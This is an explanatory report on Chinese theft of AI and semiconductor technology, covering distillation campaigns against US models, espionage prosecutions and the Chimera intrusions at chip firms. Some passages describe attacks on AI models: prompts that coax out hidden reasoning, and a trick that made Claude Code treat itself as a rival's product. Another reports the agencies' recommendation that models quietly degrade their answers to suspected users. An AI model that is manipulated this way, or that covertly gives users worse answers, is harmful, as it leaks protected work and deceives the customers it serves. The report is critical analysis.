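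Researchers improve models by running many experiments, often with each other's code and data. If every transfer needs a review and all access to the weights needs a supervisor, they will run fewer experiments. At level 5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. In RAND's example, engineers who need to fix a critical fault may not connect an outside device to the isolated network. Some of the changes also affect how companies build data centers, and RAND expected them to take years.

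It is hard to say how much damage the security measures would do to productivity and collaboration. RAND's experts disagreed most about the most damaging ones, and they also disagreed about how much good those would do. A company might avoid some of the harm by isolating only its newest models, before it offers them to customers. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it, might also help. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, but in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use.

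### Should governments require better security?

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem, even though the companies have strong reasons to protect their property.

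The best argument for requiring companies to isolate their researchers is that a company that does so alone will probably fall behind its competitors, whereas a rule would slow them all. A company also bears only part of the damage from a theft. If the MSS used a stolen model to break into hospitals and power companies, those victims would bear most of it.

There are also good arguments against a requirement. When experts disagree about which protections work, a law might make companies spend heavily on the wrong ones. RAND itself warned that an overly strict list of rules can distract a company from its particular weaknesses. A requirement could also slow research in the United States, which could help Chinese AI companies catch up without stealing anything. The government's own record is not reassuring, since intruders have stolen secrets from American intelligence agencies that take far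 greater precautions than any AI company.

These arguments apply mainly to detailed technical rules. They are much weaker against Rosen's proposal that the government share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies, or against a duty to report thefts. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, treats the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition that covers any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights. If a law required companies to report such incidents to the government, officials would at least learn of the thefts that companies detect.

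The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover the weights and the auditors get the access that RAND lacked, the auditors could check whether Anthropic and OpenAI have reached level 3.

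## Are distillation and theft by employees part of state hacking?

Distillation and theft by employees are mostly not state hacking. Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers, which doesn't require a break-in, and employees who steal usually copy files they already have permission to open. US officials often mention both alongside hacking, but in the best-known cases they have not shown that the Chinese government gave any orders.

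### Where the line falls

An incident is state hacking if somebody broke into a computer system and the state directed them to do it. Much of what people call Chinese theft of technology meets only one of these conditions, or neither.

| Case | Did anyone break in? | Did the state direct it? |
|---|---|---|
| State intrusion, such as QTFY's at the Energy Department laboratories | Yes | Probably, since the FBI says the MSS paid the contractor |
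| Distillation by six Chinese AI companies | No, though they allegedly used false accounts and resellers | US agencies say only that the government was likely aware |
| Linwei Ding's theft from Google | No, he worked there | Not proved |
| Theft of Micron's memory-chip secrets | No, employees took the files | Not proved |

State hacking can overlap with both employee theft and distillation. In 2018 US prosecutors alleged that officers of the MSS's Jiangsu bureau had recruited two employees of a French aerospace company, and that one of them had installed malware on a company computer at an officer's instruction. That would be state hacking with an employee's help. Distillation would also involve a break-in if someone did it with stolen access keys, which China-linked groups have collected with Artex.

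The difference matters to defenders because a company can't keep out a paying customer by patching its software. It also matters to diplomats because a government is responsible for its own agents but not for everything the country's companies do.

### How distillation works

To distill a model, a company writes many questions, sends them to that model, called the teacher, and throws away the bad answers. It then uses the remaining answers to train a weaker model of its own, called the student. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each successive token (word fragment) in the teacher's answers. After enough examples, the student answers similar new questions more like the teacher does.

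In the version of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student model is also trained on the probabilities the teacher model assigned to answers it did not give. AI companies reveal few of these probabilities to customers, so an outsider has to train the student mostly on the text of the teacher's answers.

Distillation is common and usually legitimate. AI companies distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google sells distillation as a service. DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that the technique can work with little data. It trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model, and one of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

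Answers are most useful for distillation when they include the reasoning behind them, because the student model can then learn the method as well as the result. AI companies therefore tend to show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get around this by telling Gemini to write its thinking in the user's language. Google said it spotted the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning.

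Distilling a model transfers much less than stealing its weights, which contain all its abilities. The new model learns only the abilities that show in the original's answers, and its owner still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. A distiller who wanted a model's hacking skills would first have to find prompts that get the model to demonstrate them.

Distillers also depend on continued access. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That may be too hopeful, because a company that loses access can't easily copy the next American model but keeps what its own model has already learned.

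### The accusations from February to June 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported in February 2026 that others had tried to distill their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

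That comes to about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have in a few weeks, which made the accounts hard to spot. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace a model's main training, but it can be very valuable in the later stages, when developers use far less data to teach a model to reason, write code or act as an agent.

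On 23 April, Kratsios took up the complaint in a White House memo, accusing "foreign entities, principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill American frontier models. He said the government would share information about the campaigns with US companies and help them coordinate. ASIS International reported that the administration was exploring ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Commentators at Lawfare doubted that any of this would frighten China's laboratories. The Chinese Embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

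Around the same time, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude. In June, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

### What the three agencies alleged in September

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most detailed accusation so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of how these companies develop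 models, not just a supplement.

The companies allegedly reached the American models through a gray market of resale services known as "transfer stations". A Chinese developer sends a question to a reseller, which passes it on through its own account and returns the answer. The American company sees only the reseller's account, so its ban on customers in China has no effect. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the resellers charge a fraction of the official price.

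The developers also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. StepFun allegedly spread its requests across a pool of employees' accounts. Other requests went through cloud providers and through services that offer many models and strip out details about the user. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. SecureWorld reports that some accounts sent thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, and that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

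Some of the companies tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning by asking it to imagine and describe the thinking behind an answer it had already given, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. MiniMax, whose engineers used Claude Code for ordinary programming, also tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

None of this requires breaking into anything. If the allegations are true, the companies lied about who they were, broke their contracts and copied something valuable, which is closer to fraud than to hacking. The agencies nonetheless classified the companies' methods using MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, which makes the conduct look more like hacking than it was.

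The agencies also recommended that American companies quietly give worse answers to customers they suspect of distillation. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

Liu Chang, the embassy spokesman, dismissed the September charges as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge a year earlier, in material published with its R1 paper in Nature. It said the data for V3, the model underlying R1, came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which V3 may have absorbed indirectly.

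CyberScoop pointed out that the American companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the companies illegally trained models on their work. Those lawsuits make it harder for the companies to argue that nobody should train a model on other people's work without permission, though they do not excuse the use of fake accounts.

### Do the dates fit?

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. At least three of the 12 were released after mid-2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released on 29 September, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*.

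DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3 after their first release, so a later version might explain the order of events. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives the dates of these updates.

| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed American models that were not yet out |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | Every Claude, Gemini and Grok model on the list, and GPT-5 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | The same |
| Last update of R1 | 28 May 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
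| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out the same day |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | None |

DeepSeek can't have used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train any version of R1, because it released the last version more than two months before GPT-5 and four months before Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The agencies' claim about V3 could be true of a later version. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for the versions it released in September 2025, and perhaps for V3.1, though it would have had only two weeks to do so. Only V3.2 came out late enough for DeepSeek to have trained it on output from Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the agencies can be right about V3 only if they counted V3.2 as a V3 model, and in that case "mid-2025" is several months too early.

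The most likely explanation is that the agencies collected every American model they believed DeepSeek had used over a year or so and listed them all under its two best-known products. They seem to have done the same with MiniMax. They list Gemini 3 Pro among the models MiniMax used to improve M2, but Google released that model about three weeks after M2.

Their list for Moonshot also looks carelessly compiled. CyberScoop counted 18 American models on it. One is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases under a license that lets anyone adapt them. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the same model under different names.

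These mistakes don't show the companies are innocent. Google and Anthropic had reported distillation from their own records months earlier, and nobody has offered another explanation for thousands of fraudulent accounts asking Claude millions of questions. But the agencies published no account records or traffic samples, so readers have to trust them to get the details right, and they got several wrong.

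The errors weaken the best-known accusation most. The agencies called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But the figure is for the original V3, released in December 2024, when GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost the only models on the agencies' list that DeepSeek could have used. DeepSeek had also said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, so people who took it for the whole cost of building the model were wrong.

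The list also doesn't explain how the first R1 learned to reason, the ability that made it famous. It includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, but omits OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek would have had the strongest motive to copy in late 2024.

### Awareness and direction

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is much weaker than saying the government ordered or paid for them. SecureWorld noted that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop went a little further than the agencies and wrote that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

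Awareness is also very easy to establish. The Chinese Embassy publicly answered the White House's accusation in April 2026, so Beijing certainly knew of the accusation by then. The agencies presumably mean that officials knew earlier, and they may have secret evidence for that. But knowing about a practice and doing nothing to stop it is different from planning it.

Google's evidence also suggests that companies were acting for themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that the attempts to extract Gemini's abilities came from researchers and private companies around the world. During 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hacking groups it tracks. Chinese state groups used Gemini for other purposes. APT31 had the model analyze ways of attacking specific American targets, and another group asked it for help with code several days a week.

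Google might have missed a state group, since one that sent its questions through a reseller would look much like a company doing the same. But an intelligence service has little reason to build its own commercial chatbot when DeepSeek and Alibaba already release theirs for anyone to download.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding's conviction, the FBI's first for AI-related economic espionage, no longer stands. The FBI's director cited it to the Senate in May 2026. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

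The files described the computers Google uses to train large AI models, including its own AI chips (called Tensor Processing Units), a network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company by June 2022, and by early 2023 he was starting his own. He promised potential investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google.

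His lawyers said the files were personal notes to help him remember his work, and that he was doing what many Silicon Valley engineers do before starting a company. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is the theft of a trade secret with the intent or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied on his late 2023 application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. They also presented evidence that he meant to work with two organizations controlled by the Chinese government.

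Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, but the signs that he wanted to work with state bodies dated from that September and October. Judge Vince Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer his earlier intent from this later conduct. Prosecutors replied that the download in December was part of the same crime, but they had not presented it to the jury as a theft. On 20 August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

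So Ding won partly because of how the prosecutors argued their case. They might have done better by focusing on December 2023, when the evidence of his interest in state bodies was stronger. Even then, they would have shown only that Ding wanted to help the Chinese government, which is all the law requires. They never claimed that the government had sent him to steal anything. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* also distinguishes between commercial recipients in China and the Chinese government.

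On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Each theft count had carried up to ten years. The short sentence may partly reflect the judge's view of the theft, which he had called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing.

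In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, the Beijing venture capital firm MiraclePlus, which had given the company seed money, and three entities tied to MiraclePlus. The department said Ding had stolen the secrets for his own benefit and that of Chinese technology companies, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). In January the Justice Department had said he stole them for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

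### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

The Micron case is much more closely connected to the Chinese state, but prosecutors failed to prove that the state-owned company involved, Fujian Jinhua, was guilty. Micron, based in Idaho, is one of three companies that make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. In 2015 the head of its Taiwanese subsidiary, Chen Zhengkun, left for UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer. He helped arrange a deal in which Fujian Jinhua, then a new company, would pay UMC to develop DRAM technology for it.

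UMC also hired engineers from Micron. One had downloaded more than 900 confidential files before he left, and he used some of them in his new job. In November 2018 the Justice Department announced charges of economic espionage and trade-secret theft against UMC, Jinhua, Chen and two of the engineers. It valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion.

UMC pleaded guilty to one trade-secret charge in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, and in return prosecutors dropped the espionage charges against it. Jinhua pleaded not guilty and chose a trial without a jury. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua of all charges because prosecutors had not proved that it had misappropriated Micron's secrets.

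UMC admitted its part in the theft from Micron. There is good reason to suspect Jinhua, which was paying for the technology and stood to gain from the theft, but a company can commission a product without knowing that its partner is using stolen files. Even if Jinhua had known, prosecutors would have needed further evidence to show that officials in Beijing or Fujian ordered the theft, because state-owned companies make many decisions without asking the government.

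### Can China's government demand what companies take?

The best argument for treating all these cases as one problem is that the Chinese state can get the technology in the end. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so the MSS could presumably tell DeepSeek to hand over distilled data or a returning engineer to hand over his files. Talent programs like the one Ding applied to can also encourage theft without anybody ordering it.

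The MSS's power to demand technology from companies gives American companies good reason to worry about every kind of loss, but it doesn't make every loss state hacking. The MSS could demand technology that a company bought or invented just as easily as technology the company stole, and having this power is not evidence that the MSS used it.

American courts have found state direction when prosecutors had the evidence. In 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of the MSS's Jiangsu bureau, of trying to steal secrets about jet engines from GE Aviation. He had invited one of the company's engineers to China to give a talk, paid him, and later asked him for specific technical information. Prosecutors had the messages between the two men, and police in Belgium had arrested Xu when he traveled there to meet the engineer. He received a 20-year sentence.

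## What is documented about intrusions at chip companies?

The best-documented break-ins at chip companies took place in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Hackers whom investigators link to China spent more than a year inside a Taiwanese company and about two years inside NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, and took confidential files from both. The closest American case involves a hardware manufacturer that prosecutors did not name. The foreign cases matter for US designs because an American company without its own factory has to send its designs to another company, possibly abroad, to have its chips made.

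### Where the copies of a design are

Suppose a company in California designs a processor and has it made in Taiwan. Its engineers write the logic description on the company's servers, often with colleagues in offices abroad. They rarely write all of it, because it is cheaper to license ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, from other companies.

The supplier of chip design software usually doesn't see the design, because the software runs on the designer's computers. But when a program fails, the designer may send the supplier the part of the design that caused the failure. Some designers rent the software as an online service, and then the whole design may be on someone else's servers.

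The manufacturer gets the complete layout, which it needs to make the masks. It then passes the finished silicon wafers to a packaging and testing company, which cuts them into chips and checks that they work. That company needs to know where the chip's electrical contacts are and what signals a good chip returns, but not how the transistors are arranged.

Customers get the chip, along with manuals and a software development kit (SDK), the code and documents they need to write programs for it. A well-equipped laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph the circuits, though this is slow and expensive for a modern processor with billions of transistors.

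| Company | Logic description | Layout | Packaging and test data | Manuals and SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier of licensed blocks | Its own blocks | Sometimes, for its own blocks | No | No |
| Design-software supplier | Sometimes parts | Sometimes parts | Rarely | No |
| Manufacturer | Usually not | Yes | Some | Usually not |
| Packaging and testing company | No | Positions of the contacts | Yes | Usually not |
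| Customer | No | Only as a finished chip | No | Yes |

Many of these companies are in Taiwan. The Taiwanese security company CyCraft points out that the island is among the top five sellers in each of contract manufacturing, packaging and testing, and chip design. A hacker could therefore find many American chip layouts without breaking into an American network.

### Chimera in Taiwan

CyCraft's *Chimera APT Threat Report*, which the company presented at a security conference in August 2020, describes break-ins during 2018 and 2019 at chip companies in the Hsinchu science park. CyCraft examined more than 30,000 computers and concluded that one group, which it named Chimera, was responsible. *Operation Chimera*, by CyCraft researchers Chen, Lin and Jiang, puts the number of companies attacked at more than seven.

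CyCraft did not name the victims but described two in detail. Each was a global leader in its part of the market and had its main research center in Taiwan.

CyCraft was already monitoring the first company's network and dates the malicious activity there to 9 and 10 December 2019. The hackers logged in remotely with a real account, using a password that CyCraft believes came from an unrelated data breach. They took control of 15 computers and six accounts.

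The hackers were in the second company's network for more than 13 months, from October 2018 to November 2019, and controlled 24 computers and eight accounts. The company noticed something odd only when it was upgrading its network, and by then too little evidence was left to show how the hackers had got in.

At the first company, the hackers disguised their malware as Google's update program and controlled it from servers on Google's cloud, so the traffic looked ordinary. They also copied the database that holds a scrambled version of every employee's password, so they could crack the passwords on their own computers.

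In both cases they then attacked the domain controller, the server that checks passwords for the whole company. They altered its login program in memory so that it also accepted a master password they had chosen. Employees' own passwords still worked, so employees had no reason to report a problem. Restarting the server would have removed the change, but companies seldom restart these servers.

Chip companies had spent heavily on protecting factory machinery and less on ordinary office computers, which CyCraft thought was the wrong priority. Chip designs are mostly found on the computers that engineers use. The focus on factories is understandable, since ransomware stopped some of TSMC's factories for a day in 2018 and cost the company $256 million, by CyCraft's figures.

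### What the hackers took in Taiwan

The hackers packed files into encrypted archives with a copy of the compression program RAR, which they had renamed to look like a television recording. CyCraft published four file and folder names from the second company, with identifying details removed. The items were a project "Roadmap" folder, a backup folder of somebody's "Workspace", a folder of "chip and SDK setting", and an installation guide for an SDK.

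CyCraft judged from their names that the stolen files seemed to include chip documents, SDKs and source code. It mentioned chip designs when describing what the hackers appeared to want, but not when describing what they had taken.

The four items differ a lot in value. Companies write installation guides for their customers, so a competitor might have got the guide by asking for it. A roadmap shows which products are coming and when. The workspace backup could contain almost anything, including a logic description. The intruders may well have taken design files, but CyCraft did not show that they did.

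The evidence for a Chinese connection is also thinner than later summaries suggest. CyCraft was highly confident that the same hackers had attacked all the companies, but it only "suspected" that they were based in China, because their methods resembled those in earlier attacks. It also said a business competitor might have been behind the attacks. Its follow-up, *Threat Attribution* (2021), called the group China-based and placed it in the UTC+8 time zone. Beijing and Taiwan are both in that zone, so it does not rule out a rival firm in Hsinchu.

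### Two years inside NXP

NXP makes chips for security-sensitive parts of phones, smart cards and electric cars. In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the hacking group Chimera had been in NXP's network from late 2017 to the beginning of 2020. According to an Ars Technica story quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Spent 2+ Years Looting Secrets of Chipmaker NXP Before Being Detected*, the hackers searched employees' mailboxes and network drives for chip designs and other intellectual property. They checked for new material every few weeks and uploaded what they wanted to cloud storage services such as Microsoft OneDrive.

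According to SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack*, hackers broke into the chipmaker NXP using passwords they had guessed or found in earlier leaks. They got around the second login step by changing the phone numbers on accounts.

NXP might not have found the hackers on its own. According to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*, investigators from the Dutch security company Fox-IT noticed connections from NXP's internet addresses while working on a break-in at the airline Transavia. Fox-IT mentioned a European chip company in a January 2021 report without naming it, and later took the report down. The public learned that the company was NXP nearly four years after NXP discovered the breach.

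Accounts differ on what the hackers took. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), an entry in the American think tank's list of state-sponsored attacks, says they stole proprietary chip designs. Van Gerven writes that "large amounts" of sensitive data left the network but that it isn't clear which designs, software or other property were included. SC Media reports that NXP has confirmed the hackers accessed its intellectual property. The hackers were looking for designs, had two years to find them and copied a lot of data, so they probably took some design files, but nobody has publicly identified a chip whose design they took.

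### What NXP said about the harm

NXP told investors very little. In its annual report for 2019, it wrote that it had become aware of "a compromise of certain of our systems" in January 2020. It did not believe there had been material harm, but it was still working out how much and what kind of data the hackers had reached. In the next year's report, NXP wrote that the compromise "did not result in a material adverse effect on our business", but did not say what it had learned about the data.

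NXP's statement does not rule out a serious theft. In securities law, "material" means roughly "important enough to affect an investor's decision", and a company with billions of dollars in sales can lose the designs of several chips without reaching that threshold. The damage could also take years to appear, either as a competitor's product or in a form no one can trace.

The company also saw little risk that anyone could replicate its designs, according to SC Media. That may be right, and Gilli and Gilli would probably agree. But a spy agency might want the design of a security chip so it could look for flaws in the phones and smart cards that contain it, which wouldn't require a factory.

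Some of the designs on NXP's network were originally American. NXP bought Freescale, the former chip business of Motorola, in 2015, and carried $8.5 billion of intangible assets from the purchase in its accounts. In 2019, while the hackers were inside its network, it bought the Wi-Fi business of the US chip designer Marvell. Nobody has reported that Chimera took any of these designs, but acquisitions like these can put American designs on a foreign company's network, as can the supply chain.

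### How good is the link between the cases?

Fox-IT and its parent company, NCC Group, investigated several break-ins between October 2019 and April 2020, and had only moderate confidence that a single group was behind them, according to Security Magazine's *Threat group abuses cloud services, targets semiconductor companies, airline industry*. CyCraft then compared Fox-IT's findings with its own and said "with high confidence" that Fox-IT's hackers were Chimera. Its main evidence was that 42 of the 67 techniques were the same in both sets of attacks.

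Many of the 42 are things nearly every intruder does, such as logging in with stolen passwords, listing the accounts on a network or scheduling a task, so the number is less impressive than it looks. The altered RAR program is a better clue. CyCraft had found a version with a single changed byte in every case it investigated in Taiwan and never worked out why anyone had changed it. The same file turned up in Fox-IT's cases. CyCraft admits that another group could have got hold of the file, but fewer people would have had it than would know how to use those common techniques.

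CyCraft had seen Chimera attack only chip companies, whereas the hackers in Europe also took passenger data from airlines. Passenger data is useful for tracking people, which a chip company has little reason to do. If one group did carry out all these attacks, it was therefore more likely working for a government than for a business rival.

### APT41 and an American hardware company

In Taiwan, Chimera also used Winnti, malware that US prosecutors associate with another group, APT41. APT41's members allegedly used it to break into a hardware manufacturer in the United States. Chinese groups share tools, so this doesn't show that Chimera and APT41 are the same people.

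The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) charges three managers of Chengdu 404. The company advertised its "patriotic spirit" and listed the police and the military among its customers. One of the managers, Jiang Lizhi, allegedly told an associate that he was "very close" to the MSS, and the two allegedly agreed that the connection protected him.

Prosecutors allege that the hackers were inside a European provider of electronic communications services from June 2015 to February 2017 and stole login details for its customers' accounts. On 12 January 2017 they used one of those accounts to get into "Manufacturer #2", an American maker of "high-end hardware" with computers in California. They installed Winnti and a second program, obtained information and caused more than $1 million in damage, including the cost of cleaning up.

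The indictment doesn't specify what information they obtained, and high-end hardware could mean servers or network equipment as easily as chips. So there is no public evidence that design files were stolen from this company, or even that it designs chips.

It isn't clear that the hackers chose the manufacturer for its technology either. They may have broken into it mainly because it was a customer of the European provider. Prosecutors say the conspirators aimed to make Chengdu 404 a commercial success and to make money for themselves. In November 2017, ten months after the break-in, Jiang advised a colleague to look up companies on stock-market websites and then check whether they had accounts with the provider. The colleague said it felt like playing the lottery. The hackers also mined cryptocurrency on some of the networks they broke into.

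A second case involves Zhang Haoran and Tan Dailin. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019) accuses them of hacking "high-technology and similar organizations" from 2011 to 2018, a category that could include chip companies. However, of the six victims that the indictment introduces by letter, five are companies associated with video games and one is a person who worked for a software company.

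The US Department of Justice's announcement of both cases, *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged* (2020), lists "computer hardware manufacturers" among more than 100 victims. Prosecutors said the hackers stole source code, customer data, business information and code-signing certificates, which let malware pass as a legitimate company's software. The announcement does not mention chip designs. All five Chinese defendants were fugitives, so no court has tested the allegations against them.

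### The phishing campaigns of 2024 and 2025

The next detailed account is *Phish and Chips* (2025), which the email security company Proofpoint published that July. It covers three groups that sent deceptive emails to Taiwan's chip industry, or to people who study it, between March and June 2025, and a fourth group from autumn 2024. Proofpoint gives provisional names beginning with "UNK" to groups it has not watched for long.

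| Group | When | Targets | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK_ColtCentury | October 2024 | Legal staff at a Taiwanese chip organization | Harmless emails to start a conversation |
| UNK_SparkyCarp | November 2024 and March 2025 | The same Taiwanese chip company both times | In March, a false security warning with a link to a fake login page |
| UNK_DropPitch | April and May 2025 | Chip analysts at several large investment banks | An invented investment firm that wanted to collaborate |
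| UNK_FistBump | May and June 2025 | Recruiters at chip manufacturers, packagers, testers and suppliers | Job applications from a supposed graduate student |

UNK_FistBump sent its job applications from Taiwanese university accounts that it had probably hijacked. The applicant, "Xue Hao" of National Taiwan University, was looking for specialist jobs, including one in "bumping", the packaging step in which a company puts tiny balls of solder on a chip to connect it. Recruiters have to open files from strangers, which makes them a convenient target even for hackers with no interest in recruitment.

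Opening the job application displayed a real-looking résumé and installed malware in the background. In one case the same archive contained two separate infections, perhaps in case one failed. From late May, the group mostly used a program called Voldemort, which receives commands through a Google Sheets spreadsheet.

Proofpoint had previously seen only TA415, its name for APT41, use Voldemort. TA415 had also written to Taiwanese chip companies from hijacked university accounts. Proofpoint still kept UNK_FistBump separate because that group encrypted its malware differently and ran part of its operation from a fixed server address, which TA415 seldom does. This caution is sensible, but some of the four groups in the table could turn out to be the same group.

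UNK_DropPitch seems to have been less skilled. Its malware treated its own server's greeting as a command, and Proofpoint saw typing errors that suggested someone was entering commands by hand. If a computer looked interesting, the group installed a legitimate Intel remote-management program, which an administrator might not question.

Particle News' *China-linked hackers escalate cyber espionage against Taiwan's chip industry* reports an estimated 15 to 20 targets, both organizations and individuals, including analysts at a US-based bank. It describes the malware as a way to harvest design and financial data. That goes further than Proofpoint, which reported no stolen design files and did not say how many targets, if any, lost data. Beijing denied involvement.

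### Did spying on chip companies increase?

Proofpoint's Mark Kelly said the hackers had targeted some organizations that the company had never seen targeted before, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chinese hackers target Taiwan chip sector and investment analysts* (2025). Until March 2025, Proofpoint had seen only occasional attempts against the chip industry. It thinks the change reflects China's wish to make its own chips, which American and Taiwanese export controls have made more urgent.

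That explanation is plausible, but Proofpoint mainly sees email. It says many of the established Chinese groups now break in through internet-facing equipment, while newer groups have taken up phishing. Chimera got into one of its Taiwanese victims with a stolen password, which an email filter could not have stopped. Phishing did increase, but it is hard to tell from an email company's records whether spying on chip companies as a whole increased too.

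Phishing groups may also handle only the first stage of a larger operation. *Tall Tales* (2026), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab on the surveillance of journalists and Chinese critics abroad, describes a China-linked group that probably only breaks into email accounts. Citizen Lab thinks the group might have a contract for just that job, with other groups using the access afterward. If spying on chip companies works the same way, Proofpoint could detect the groups that gain access without ever seeing those that copy the files.

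### Designs or market information?

Investment analysts who follow Taiwanese chip companies know, or try to work out, how many chips a factory can make, which customers have reserved its capacity, how many of the chips are faulty and how export controls are affecting orders. Hackers who get into their mailboxes may also find forecasts that their banks have not yet published, but they will not find chip layouts.

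A Chinese official could use this information to judge which foreign suppliers the country can't yet do without, and a Chinese phone company could use it to buy ahead of a shortage. A contractor who hacks for profit might trade on it, though it wouldn't help any of the three make a better processor.

The legal staff whom UNK_ColtCentury approached probably have more information about business than about engineering. They handle contracts, patent disputes and license applications, so their files would show who supplies whom and on what terms. But hackers can also use a lawyer's account to reach the engineers' servers, so the choice of target doesn't show which kind of information they wanted.

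In June 2025, UNK_DropPitch used some of the same servers to target academics and think tanks in the United States. These later targets give a better idea of the group's interests, since their mailboxes are more likely to contain economic and political information than chip designs.

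## What is documented about hacking aimed at quantum technology?

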